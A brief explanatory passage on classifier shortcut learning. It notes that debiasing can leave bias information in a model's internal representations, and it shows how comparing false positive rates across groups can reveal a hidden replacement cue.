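The old cue can also remain inside the network without affecting the score. *HuaSLIM* (Ren and Xiong, 2023) cites earlier findings that some methods for reducing shortcut use left more information about the bias in a model's internal representations. Later training might make the classifier use that information again, so developers should repeat the tests after each update.

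Error rates for whole groups can reveal a replacement cue that nobody thought to test. In the earlier two-group example, if a repair lowers the false positive rate for posts with the cue from 40% to 2% and changes nothing else, both groups should have a rate of 2%. If the first group's rate is still 10%, the classifier is responding to something else in that group's posts.
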